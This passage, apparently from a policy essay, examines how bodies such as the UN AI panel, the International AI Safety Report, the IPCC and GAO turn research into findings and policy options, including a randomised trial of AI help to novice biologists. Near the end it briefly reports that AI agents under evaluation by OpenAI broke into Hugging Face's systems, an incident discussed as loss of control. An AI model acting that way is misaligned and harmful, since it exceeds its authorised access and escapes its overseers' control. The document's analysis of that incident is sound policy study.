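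Governments can still influence a report that they can't edit. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The panel's report for the United Nations shows that the office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The panel tries to limit the office's influence by having the staff who help draft and edit answer to the panel on substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help, but the report doesn't give the amounts. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. By then the members will have published their first full annual report, knowing that the governments reading it can end the panel.

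### The International AI Safety Report

The UK has a much larger role in the *International AI Safety Report* than other governments. It commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the second edition. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The British Crown also owns the copyright.

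The original rules, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which was to meet at least twice during work on each report. The Chair and the secretariat had to seek consensus among these nominees. If they couldn't reach it, the Chair decided, and nominees who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

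When the UK government announced these rules, it said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. But they left out the IPCC's best-known practice, which lets governments block a sentence. The footnotes were a sensible substitute, because a government could put a serious objection on record and readers would see both the finding and the objection.

The UK wrote the dispute rules for the first report only, but the arrangements for the 2026 edition were similar. Bengio and colleagues state that the advisory panel provided "technical feedback only", that the writers jointly had full discretion and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. Governments could still comment on drafts through the panel members they had chosen. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, published in July 2025, included university professors, but also an adviser from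 the European Commission's AI Office and the chief scientific adviser of the British department responsible for AI. The members' job included promoting the findings in their own countries.

That list also included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, who was no longer listed by February 2026. The second edition names 29 countries that nominated someone, including China, along with the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the UN. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons for declining are unclear.

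The US decision probably reduced the report's influence in Washington somewhat, but the writers didn't have to change the text to keep American support or remove anything after losing it. But the 29 governments that stayed have promised very little. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a minister whose country nominated an adviser can reject any finding without contradicting an earlier commitment.

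### How governments approve an IPCC summary

An IPCC working group produces a full report, often more than a thousand pages long, and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Governments treat the two differently. They "accept" the full report, which means that they regard it as a comprehensive and balanced account without having agreed to each sentence. They "approve" the summary line by line, in these steps:

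1. The member governments agree on the outline of the report. They and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the working group's bureau selects them.
2. The authors write a first draft for outside experts to review, then a second draft for both experts and governments. They have to consider every comment.
3. The authors draft the summary and governments send written comments on it.
4. Delegates meet for several days, with the scientists who lead the working group in the chair. They go through the summary one sentence at a time, and any government can propose a change. Authors in the room check that the new wording agrees with the full report.
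5. If delegates can't agree on a passage, a smaller group works on it separately and brings a new version back.
6. Once nobody objects to a sentence, the chair brings down the gavel and the meeting moves on. A passage that never reaches this point doesn't appear in the summary.

The authors have real power at the fourth step, because they can refuse wording that the evidence doesn't support. They have much less power to stop governments from making the summary less informative by deleting true sentences. A summary has to leave out nearly everything in the full report, so leaving out one more sentence doesn't make it inaccurate.

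Consensus among so many governments is a demanding standard. Suppose each of the 195 members had a 1% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, and they decided independently. The chance that nobody would object is 0.99 to the power of 195, or about 14%. Real governments act in blocs, many don't attend, and most objections lead to new wording instead of a deletion. Still, the calculation shows why even a sentence that almost every government finds acceptable can be hard to approve. Oweke says that approval has become increasingly difficult as climate change has become more politicised. The IPCC is also reviewing its principles, and a paper for that review (IPCC, 2026) mentions advice on principles that members have found hard to interpret or put into practice.

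### The figures that governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report by Working Group III, which deals with limiting emissions. The draft included figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by income. Some governments objected to the grouping, and the approved summary did not include the figures, though they remained in the longer underlying documents.

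The grouping mattered because the 1992 UN climate convention gives heavier duties to a list of countries that counted as developed at the time. China, India and Brazil are not on that list. Sorting countries by income splits up the developing countries, and China then belonged to the upper-middle-income group, which was responsible for much of the recent growth in emissions. Governments were also negotiating the agreement they would adopt in Paris the following year, and a chart in an approved IPCC summary could have helped anyone who wanted richer developing countries to take on more of the work.

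Three papers by participants appeared together in the journal Science that July. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi (2014), in *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, were the most critical of what governments had done. They thought policymakers had lost useful information because it was politically awkward, and they wanted researchers to develop better ways to group countries. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, doubted that politicians had simply suppressed science. The way countries are grouped can suggest who ought to act, so in their view governments had reason to contest it. Edenhofer and Minx (2014), in *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*, defended joint approval by scientists and governments, a process Edenhofer had helped to lead as co-chair of the working group.

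Leaving the figures out of the summary still mattered, though "censorship" seems too strong a word because anyone could look them up elsewhere. Governments spent hours in Berlin arguing over the summary because ministers and journalists read it and mostly don't read the rest.

Dubash and colleagues make the stronger argument about neutrality. Income groups and the 1992 list are both chosen categories, not plain facts about the atmosphere, and the choice between them changes the result readers see, as the classification of borderline slides does in Douglas's dioxin example. This is a reason to show both groupings, but governments removed one without adding the other. Following Betz's advice to report the results under each reasonable method would have kept the information and made the choice visible. The consensus rule makes this harder because each side can veto the version it dislikes, so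 a dispute may easily end with neither grouping in the summary.

### What approval gains and what it costs

Governments that approve a text find it harder to dispute later. A delegate in climate negotiations can't easily call a finding doubtful after colleagues from the same government agreed to it word by word, although the approval doesn't oblige that government to cut emissions. In return, governments can remove findings that embarrass them. If authors control the text, those findings stay in, but no government has accepted them.

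The executive summary of the UN panel's first report includes comparisons between countries of the kind that caused trouble in Berlin. According to the summary, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. These comparisons could support demands that the two countries share access or accept special duties. If the panel had followed the IPCC's rules, either government could have asked for them to be removed. It's impossible to know whether either would have, but the United States had already voted against appointing the panel's members.

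Line-by-line approval would also slow the panel down. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a full cycle of reports, while the AI panel published its first report about four months after its first meeting. The AI panel has to produce a report every year, and findings about AI may be out of date by the time 195 governments agree on them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes. To encourage political support, the council could also amend the wording, with a two-thirds majority required for each amendment.

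The Oxford proposal differs from the IPCC mainly in how it handles disagreement. The IPCC leaves out a disputed sentence until everyone accepts it, whereas the Oxford proposal would keep the sentence unless two-thirds of the council wanted to change it. In a council of 30, ten members could object to a finding and still fail to remove it, though they could explain their objection in a footnote. The finding would carry less political weight than one that every government had approved, and a two-thirds majority could still rewrite it. But the proposal would have protected figures like those in Berlin from a few determined opponents, while giving governments more of a stake in the text than they have now.

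### How a limit on scope removes options

Governments can also exclude a subject from a report before anyone starts writing it. The exclusion of military topics from the UN panel's mandate expanded during the negotiations. The second revised draft of the UN General Assembly resolution used the words "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third draft stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch military development or use. By 17 July 2025, the fourth draft also applied the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The final resolution keeps this wording.

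Because of this change, the members did not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons in their first report. They also treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside their mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". This boundary is hard to draw, because an AI model that helps someone design a pathogen can give the same help to a terrorist and to a government laboratory. The panel may assess the evidence about the terrorist, but it has no mandate to report a finding that the government laboratory is the greater danger.

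Suppose a government asks how it could reduce the risk of biological attacks that use AI. An assessment without the limit might consider requiring safety tests before a model's release, making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, and negotiating an international agreement on how armed forces may use AI in biology. The UN panel could discuss the first two but would have to leave out the third, even if the evidence for it were the strongest. A reader might then reasonably conclude that the choice was between testing models and checking customers, although nobody had rejected the international agreement on its merits.

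A limit on what a panel can examine can also make the remaining options look better or worse than they are. For example, a rule might require outside testing before public release but exempt models for military customers. Developers might respond by selling their riskiest systems to armed forces first. A panel that can't examine military uses would struggle to count that effect against the rule, so the rule would appear more effective than it is, even if the panel described its civilian effects correctly.

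Experts sometimes narrow the question themselves. After wide consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The change was reasonable, because a narrower report can go deeper and the UN panel can deal with the broader concerns. But the division could make policies harder to compare. For example, a rule that let outside testers read users' conversations might help them discover misuse but also expose private information. If one report estimates the safety gain and leaves privacy to another, a government has to combine the two and may not realise it needs to.

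The two kinds of limit differ in how easily someone can undo them. The 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report* let the Chair set the scope, so the Chair could bring privacy back in a later edition without asking governments to negotiate. Only the General Assembly can change the UN panel's military ban, but the panel's members can tell readers which options they can't consider because of it. They explain the ban near the end of their first report, but not in the executive summary, where a busy minister would be most likely to see it.

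## Turning research results into findings a decision can use

Within its mandate, an assessment body has to summarize hundreds of studies in a few sentences that a minister will read, and show how sure it is of each sentence.

### From studies to a graded finding

Authors first choose a cut-off date for the studies they will count and decide whether to accept work that no journal has reviewed. An AI assessment can hardly exclude such work, because much of what is known about the newest models comes from the companies that built them. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025. They put an asterisk beside references that AI companies published themselves, so readers can discount them.

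Some evidence is missing no matter which rule the authors choose. Testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons could violate national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often test harmless substitute tasks. Some researchers withhold results they consider too sensitive, and governments classify much of what they know about how other states use AI.

The experts then judge the quality of each study by its design, how many people took part, who paid for it and whether it measured what the government cares about. AI studies often fall short on the last point. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists in a written test on solving problems in virology laboratories, but a government wants to know whether a person using o3 would succeed in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform on tests before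 release and how they perform in practice.

Good studies may disagree, and an expert body has to work out why. The United Nations panel's July 2026 report cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the US figure covers only young workers and the panel gives no Danish figure for the same ages, so part of the difference may come from which workers the studies covered.

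Finally, the authors choose words for how sure they are. The IPCC gives its authors two scales of calibrated language, meaning fixed words for degrees of likelihood or confidence. The likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, list its seven main phrases:

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
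| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The confidence scale describes how far readers can rely on a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. In its 2007 report, the IPCC also gave each level a numerical chance of being correct: at least 9 in 10 for "very high", about 8 in 10 for "high", about 5 in 10 for "medium", about 2 in 10 for "low" and less than 1 in 10 for "very low". The IPCC dropped the numbers in its 2010 guidance and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

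A body might want separate scales for likelihood and confidence because experts can be much surer of one estimate than another, even when the probabilities are the same. Everyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Experts might also put the chance that a new AI model could help a novice make a weapon at 50%, but with very low confidence because nobody has tested it. More research would be very valuable for the estimate about the model, but not for the one about the coin.

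### How people read the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's phrases as intended. In their first experiment, reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, people read sentences from the 2007 report and gave a number for each phrase. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, one of the four groups had no guidance, another could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time, and the other two saw a range of numbers beside each phrase. Readers' numbers differed significantly from the official ones even when they could look up the definitions.

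Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated the test with more than 10,000 people, in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase brought readers' estimates closer to that range. The pattern held across languages, so better translation alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

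Reading probability terms as closer to 50% than intended can lead a government to underestimate some risks and overestimate others. Suppose a panel writes that one kind of AI accident is "very likely" and another is "very unlikely". A minister who reads the first as 70% and the second as 25% will prepare too little for the first and too much for the second.

Readers also disagree about what "unlikely" means. Some take it to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance, according to research that Juanchich (2020) reviews. Two ministers could agree to a sentence containing "unlikely" and later find that they had understood it very differently.

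The choice of probability word can also change which outcome people think of. The IPCC recommends negative phrases such as "unlikely" for outcomes with a low probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) tested this advice in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* by showing people a graph of projected sea-level rise and asking them to pick an amount that was "unlikely". Most chose an amount outside the range that the climate models projected. People seldom did this when the phrase was "a small probability". Many of the worst AI outcomes have a low but real probability, and a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean "outside what the experts expect" may stop thinking about an outcome that the experts were trying to warn about.

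Researchers have proposed two ways to make probability phrases clearer. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) derived a new set of phrases from how people use them, with one phrase for each of four ranges that don't overlap. They found that readers understood this set better than the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors print a narrower range beside the phrase when the data support one, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

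Budescu's proposal would help a government decide whether to delay an AI model. In the earlier example, experts put the probability that a model was dangerous at 0.3, and one government's threshold for delay was 0.1. On the IPCC's scale, 0.3 and 0.05 are both "unlikely", but this government should delay at 0.3 and not at 0.05. It can't decide from the word alone, but it can from "unlikely (25%–33%)", because the whole range is above its threshold. Many forecasters prefer words because a single number suggests more precision than they have, but a range mostly avoids that problem.

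### How the two AI reports express doubt

The UN panel's July report has no fixed scale for likelihood or confidence, and Bengio and colleagues do not define one when explaining how they wrote their report. Both reports use everyday words instead. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely" automate many kinds of knowledge work, and that it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. A reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%, or whether the three plausible futures are equally probable.

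The phrase "cannot rule out" appears often in this field and is even less informative. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. When the UN panel launched its report, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Statements like these are true whether the probability is one in a million or nine in ten. They fairly describe what experts don't know, but a government also needs to know whether the experts have looked hard and found little or have barely looked.

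The reports describe disagreement better than probability. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find the scenarios implausible, while others find them likely enough to deserve attention given their severity. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave and how people will use them. This helps readers see which evidence might change someone's mind. But readers can't tell from "some experts" whether five people or most of the field hold a view.

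The UN panel treats productivity more precisely. It cites a survey in which the median economist expected AI to add about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. A footnote adds that most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same rate of AI progress. They mainly disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI. Better forecasts of the technology would therefore not settle for a finance minister how much AI will raise productivity.

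The panel is less precise elsewhere. It lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological misuse and whether governance measures work. It calls the evidence "thin" in one area and "still emerging" in another, and the biological risk "poorly understood". A government with money for only two research programmes would want to rank these areas, but it couldn't do so from these words.

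A likelihood scale would not have helped where the authors couldn't defend a probability. They could still have used the IPCC's confidence levels, which require only a judgement about the evidence and the degree of scientific agreement.

### One trial from laboratory to report

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to complete five tasks without a teacher. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

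An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

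The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Success with AI relative to internet only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The most basic central task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times (not statistically significant) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the results together | – | – | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |

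The trial can't show whether AI helps or hinders amateur virologists, because the interval in the first row runs from a large disadvantage to an advantage of more than two and a half times. A headline such as "AI gives no help to amateur virologists" would therefore be wrong. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

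The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave an 85.5% probability that AI raises success on a typical task. This is weaker evidence than the main measure because they chose the analysis after the trial, and researchers who can choose among analyses may settle on one that gives a clearer answer. Other results also suggest that AI helps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and people with AI finished the most basic central task about six days sooner.

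The trial also suggests why high scores on written tests may not lead to success in a laboratory. On one of the harder tasks the models often gave wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone perform them. On the one task where the researchers checked, participants who used AI more did no better. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so users with more skill might have got more help.

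Bengio and colleagues published their report in the same month, but their evidence stopped before December. They called the evidence on real-world help "mixed". Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small. A newer study, described in Anthropic's own documentation of its Claude Opus 4 model, had found substantial help. Bengio and colleagues wrote that larger studies were needed to confirm such results, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped to fund one whose results were not yet available. This was probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Forum co-funded. If so, the largest study on the question came a few weeks too late to be included in the main international report on it.

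By July, the UN panel could have used the trial. The panel wrote that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. It added that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, are poorly understood. The panel cited no sources for these statements, so readers can't tell which studies it means or whether it considered the trial.

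The second statement is fair, but the first is too confident. The panel did have grounds for the first statement. It cites the report by Bengio and colleagues, which covers the written virology test, the study from Anthropic and AI systems that can operate specialist biology software for people who could not use it themselves. The trial's estimate for a typical task points in the same direction, but the interval around that estimate includes the possibility of no effect, and the trial's main measure showed no benefit. The trial also did not test whether anyone could obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or deploy a biological agent.

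A reader of the panel's sentence also can't tell how large the effect might be, which models researchers tested or whether the help went to novices or to trained biologists. A graded finding from the trial could have kept most of this in little more space:

> Novices using mid-2025 AI models were likely (about 85% probability) to do better at a typical laboratory task than those using the internet alone. The best estimate is that their success rate was 1.4 times as high, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Confidence is low because the estimate comes from a later analysis of a single trial. The trial was too small to show whether AI helped novices complete the whole sequence of tasks.

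### What a decision-maker would still need

Even this finding covers only part of the risk. Suppose *N* people a year try to make a biological weapon, each has a probability *p* of succeeding without AI, and each success does harm *H*. If AI multiplies the chance of success by *r*, the additional harm to expect each year is

*N* × *p* × (*r* − 1) × *H*.

The trial helps to estimate *r*, and only for separate tasks with models from 2025. It gives no estimate of how many people would try or how much harm they would do, and it provides little evidence about *p*, because a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid the police.

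These unknown quantities may matter more than the one the trial estimated. The top of the trial's range for *r* is about three and a half times the bottom, but experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about *p*. A government that paid for a second trial five times as large would get a better estimate of *r* but might remain almost as uncertain about the danger. It might learn more from intelligence on who is trying to make such weapons, or from a test of how easily people can buy the materials.

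A government could also overestimate or underestimate *r* by relying on the trial. Its models had no filters, so ordinary users of the same models would probably have got less help. People with newer models or more experience could get more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, which is often what a security ministry asks about. The ministry would need a separate test with the best available models and people trained to use them.

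### How quickly findings go out of date

Newer models became available during the eight-week trial, but participants had already done most of their work. They got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 after six weeks and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems could handle software tasks roughly three to six times as long by the time the panel's report came out, about ten months after the trial ended. People's laboratory skill need not improve at the same speed, since a better chatbot doesn't improve their manual dexterity. But a minister reading the report in July 2026 could not safely assume that a result from the previous summer still held.

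Findings about what AI can't do go out of date sooner than findings about what it can do. If a model has found a serious flaw in widely used software, a later model can probably do so too. But a finding that models give novices little help may no longer be true after the next release. Authors should therefore give the date and the names of the models, especially for negative results, and ideally state which new result would make them withdraw the negative finding.

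Both AI bodies publish shorter documents between their main reports. The *International AI Safety Report* issued two "key updates" in October and November 2025, the first mainly about capabilities and the second about safeguards and risk management. The UN panel has promised to update its findings during the year and to publish thematic briefs as developments arise. In July it named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the likely subjects.

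The panel's first brief assessed an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released the brief on 21 September, in an unedited advance version, so that governments would have it during the General Assembly's high-level week. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control in the brief, nor does it treat uncertainty about whether one will happen as evidence that people will stay in control.

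This is a careful way to learn from a single event. Elsewhere in the press release, the panel is less careful. It states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without saying how confident its members are or whether any of them disagreed.

Governments may also struggle to combine an update with an older report when the two define a term differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's brief defines it as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people eventually stopped could meet the second definition without meeting the first. A minister comparing the two documents might conclude that the danger had arrived within seven months,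 even though part of the change came from the new definition. Since Bengio helps to lead both bodies, they should be able to agree on a shared definition, or at least explain the difference.

A body that writes quickly also has less time for outside review. If it responds mainly to incidents, its subjects will depend on what makes the news, and slow changes and negative results rarely do. The novice trial is an obvious candidate for a short brief, because it is a large study on a severe risk and complicates a sentence the panel has already published. However, biology was not among the subjects the panel named in July.

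## Drawing up the list of policy options

A government that knows how much AI helps novices in a laboratory still needs a list of what it could do about the danger. It could require filters on models, make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, pay for more research or change nothing. Whoever draws up the list also decides which options to leave off.

GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) is a guide to this work for the agency's staff. In a plan for its larger science office, GAO (2019) explained that policy options would give Congress a broader base of information for its decisions. By the time it published the handbook, GAO had included options in four technology assessments, two of them about AI in health care.

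GAO defines policy options as alternatives that policymakers could consider to increase a technology's benefits or reduce its problems. It counts legislators, agencies, standards bodies and companies as policymakers. It addresses the options to all of them rather than to one agency and, unlike in its audits, does not endorse any of the options. GAO also tells readers that a list may be incomplete and that they are free to do something else.

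### GAO's five steps

GAO summarises the procedure as five steps, though it expects its teams to go back and revise earlier ones as they learn more.

| Step | What goes in | Whom the team consults | What comes out | Where a value judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the policy objective | The request from Congress, a first search of the literature and earlier GAO work | The requesters, GAO's own specialists and a few outside experts | An objective, and a record of what the team left out | Whose problem to address, and what would count as solving it |
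| Gather evidence | Studies, data, interviews, surveys and site visits | Agencies, researchers, companies, non-profit groups and people the technology affects | Findings about the technology's benefits and problems | Whom to ask, and how far to trust people with a stake in the result |
| Identify options and dimensions | Proposals from the literature and from experts | Experts and other interested groups | A provisional list, and the effects on which to compare the options | Which options are relevant and feasible, and which effects matter |
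| Analyse the options | Evidence about each option | Experts on the law, the economics and the technology | Advantages, drawbacks and uncertainties of each option | How far to look for side effects, and when to stop |
| Present the results | The analysis | Agencies and outside experts, who review the draft | Options with their "opportunities" and "considerations", and no overall ranking | Which drawbacks are important enough to print |

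The objective influences the list most, because the team judges every later suggestion against it. A team that sets no policy objective can't include options. GAO tells its teams to choose an objective that is not biased for or against any course of action, but this is difficult. In a 2020 assessment of AI tools for patient care, the objective was to maximise the tools' benefits and mitigate their challenges. That allows both options that would increase hospitals' use of the tools and options that would reduce it. In an assessment of 5G mobile networks the same year, the objective was to achieve the networks' expected capabilities and uses in the United States. This doesn't favour any one way of building the networks, but it assumes that the country wants them. A proposal to build them more slowly would have failed to meet the objective, even if it had merit.

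GAO's teams often consult widely. The 5G team interviewed officials, companies and researchers, held a meeting of experts and sent a questionnaire to 146 interested parties. For an assessment of farming in dry areas, another team interviewed farmers and modelled water use in a sample river basin. GAO asks its teams to seek out people who disagree, including groups that a technology could affect in different ways, without letting any of them have undue influence. That takes judgement, because the people who would have to pay a cost often know the most about it.

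Once a team has a provisional list, it may group similar options and drop those outside the assessment's scope. It also chooses the dimensions on which to compare the rest. GAO suggests relevance to the objective, effects on interested groups, cost and feasibility, legal implications, size of impact, ease of implementation, timing, uncertainty and unintended consequences. The choice of dimensions can favour an option before anyone has estimated its effects. For example, a rule that gave outside testers complete access to AI models would look better than it is if the comparison left out the risk of theft.

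GAO doesn't want a single overall ranking of the options in the final document. It says that each option meets some goals better than others, and that policymakers can choose according to their own goals. In effect, GAO asks its teams to state which options work better if policymakers have a particular goal.

### GAO's options for generative AI

In April 2025 GAO published options for reducing the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The project began in November 2023, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the project database of a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices.

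Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters had asked GAO to assess the technology's potential harms and how to mitigate them, according to Markey's office in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025). GAO also asked which policy options could "enhance the benefits". This addition was sensible because a team that looks only for ways to reduce harm may overlook the drawbacks of a restriction.

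GAO found that companies generally do not report how much energy and water their generative AI uses. It also had difficulty making definitive statements about the risks to people, partly because the technology changes quickly and developers keep some key technical information private. Its public summary lists six policy options, including a status quo option for each of these two subjects.

| Subject | Option | Example of what it could involve | Opportunities and considerations |
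|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Maintain the status quo | Continue technical innovation and current federal work | Innovation may address some problems without additional resources. Current efforts may not fully address the problems, given gaps in knowledge and uncertain demand. |
| Environment | Improve data collection and reporting | Encourage companies to share data on energy, water, emissions and disposal of equipment | Policymakers could see which effects to address. Companies may regard the data as proprietary, and it could be hard to separate generative AI from other computing. |
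| Environment | Encourage innovation | Encourage more efficient models, training methods and hardware | This may need better data from companies, which may resist until they understand the costs. |
| People | Maintain the status quo | Continue the policy actions already under way | Existing actions, some of them not fully implemented, may not fully address the effects of generative AI. |
| People | Encourage use of AI frameworks | Promote existing guides to managing AI risks, including GAO's own | Developers could manage risks better and be more open. Testing and outside review may be insufficient, costly and slow. |
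| People | Share best practices and establish standards | Have standards bodies identify where standards would help most | Agreement among many public and private groups can take a lot of time and money. |

GAO writes that policymakers "could" take each action and that each action "may" have a certain effect. This caution makes the options hard to tell apart. Under both status quo options, GAO warns that current efforts "may not fully address" the problems, which is true of almost any policy. A reader can't tell whether GAO expects current efforts to solve most of the problem or hardly any of it.

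Readers may also mistake options for recommendations, even when the wording is careful. Covering the assessment for the trade publication MeriTalk, Weslan Hansen described the options as "recommendations for policymakers", then added that policymakers could also do nothing.

Including the status quo helps readers compare each action with what would happen anyway. GAO defines it as taking no action beyond current efforts, but conditions can still change under it. For example, the assessment cites an estimate that data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. To be comparable with the other options, a status quo option should therefore include a forecast that covers laws governments have passed but not yet enforced and steps companies already plan to take.

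The list also needs to present the case for the status quo fairly. GAO does this for environmental effects, where it says waiting might save resources. Its entry on human effects mentions neither savings nor the chance to learn more before writing rules for a technology that changes quickly. That entry alone gives a reader little reason to wait, although a legislator might have good reasons to do so.

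A more serious gap in the list is that none of the options in the summary would require companies to disclose anything, even though GAO found that they don't disclose enough. Under these options, government could "encourage" reporting, and companies could provide it. Legislators who think companies will refuse can't learn from the summary what compulsory reporting would achieve or cost, or why GAO left it out. GAO also asked the broader question of how to enhance the benefits of generative AI, but this had little effect on the list. None of the options is mainly about spreading those benefits, for example by helping small businesses use the technology.

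### When options come last

In May 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out a method for comparing the United States with other countries in AI. Four senators, two from each party, had requested the report. An analyst using the method chooses an outcome that policymakers care about, selects indicators, analyses the data and finally develops policy options.

GAO separates the indicators into drivers, which help cause an outcome, and signals, which show progress towards it. In its example, which compares countries' ability to influence global AI standards, research spending is a driver and the number of AI patents is a signal. A weak driver suggests a policy option because a government can try to strengthen it. The example leads to the option of improving partnerships between government and business.

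This order lets analysts respond to weaknesses they have found, but they collect the data to compare countries, and those data may not show whether a proposed action would work. A minister who knows that a country spends little on AI research still doesn't know whether a tax credit or a new public laboratory would raise spending more. In the handbook, by contrast, GAO tells its teams to begin work on options early so that they can gather evidence about them. An analyst using the newer method could gather that evidence after drawing up the options.

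The options this method produces also depend on the objective it starts from. If policymakers ask how to be more competitive, the list is unlikely to include an action that would make AI safer but reduce competitiveness. GAO does mention that the country needs to consider risks such as job losses and higher energy use. Analysts could compare the options on those risks, even if reducing them is never an objective.

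### How a list goes wrong

An assessment body can produce a misleading list of options without intending to. GAO's handbook helps with some of the problems below, but the remedies need to go further than it does.

**The team fixes the objective too early.** If a government asks how to get outside testers into AI companies, every option will be a form of outside testing, and nobody will consider limits on how people use a model after its release. One possible means has become the aim. A better objective would be to reduce the harm that released models do while keeping useful models available. This wording still involves value judgements, but supporters and opponents of testing could both accept it.

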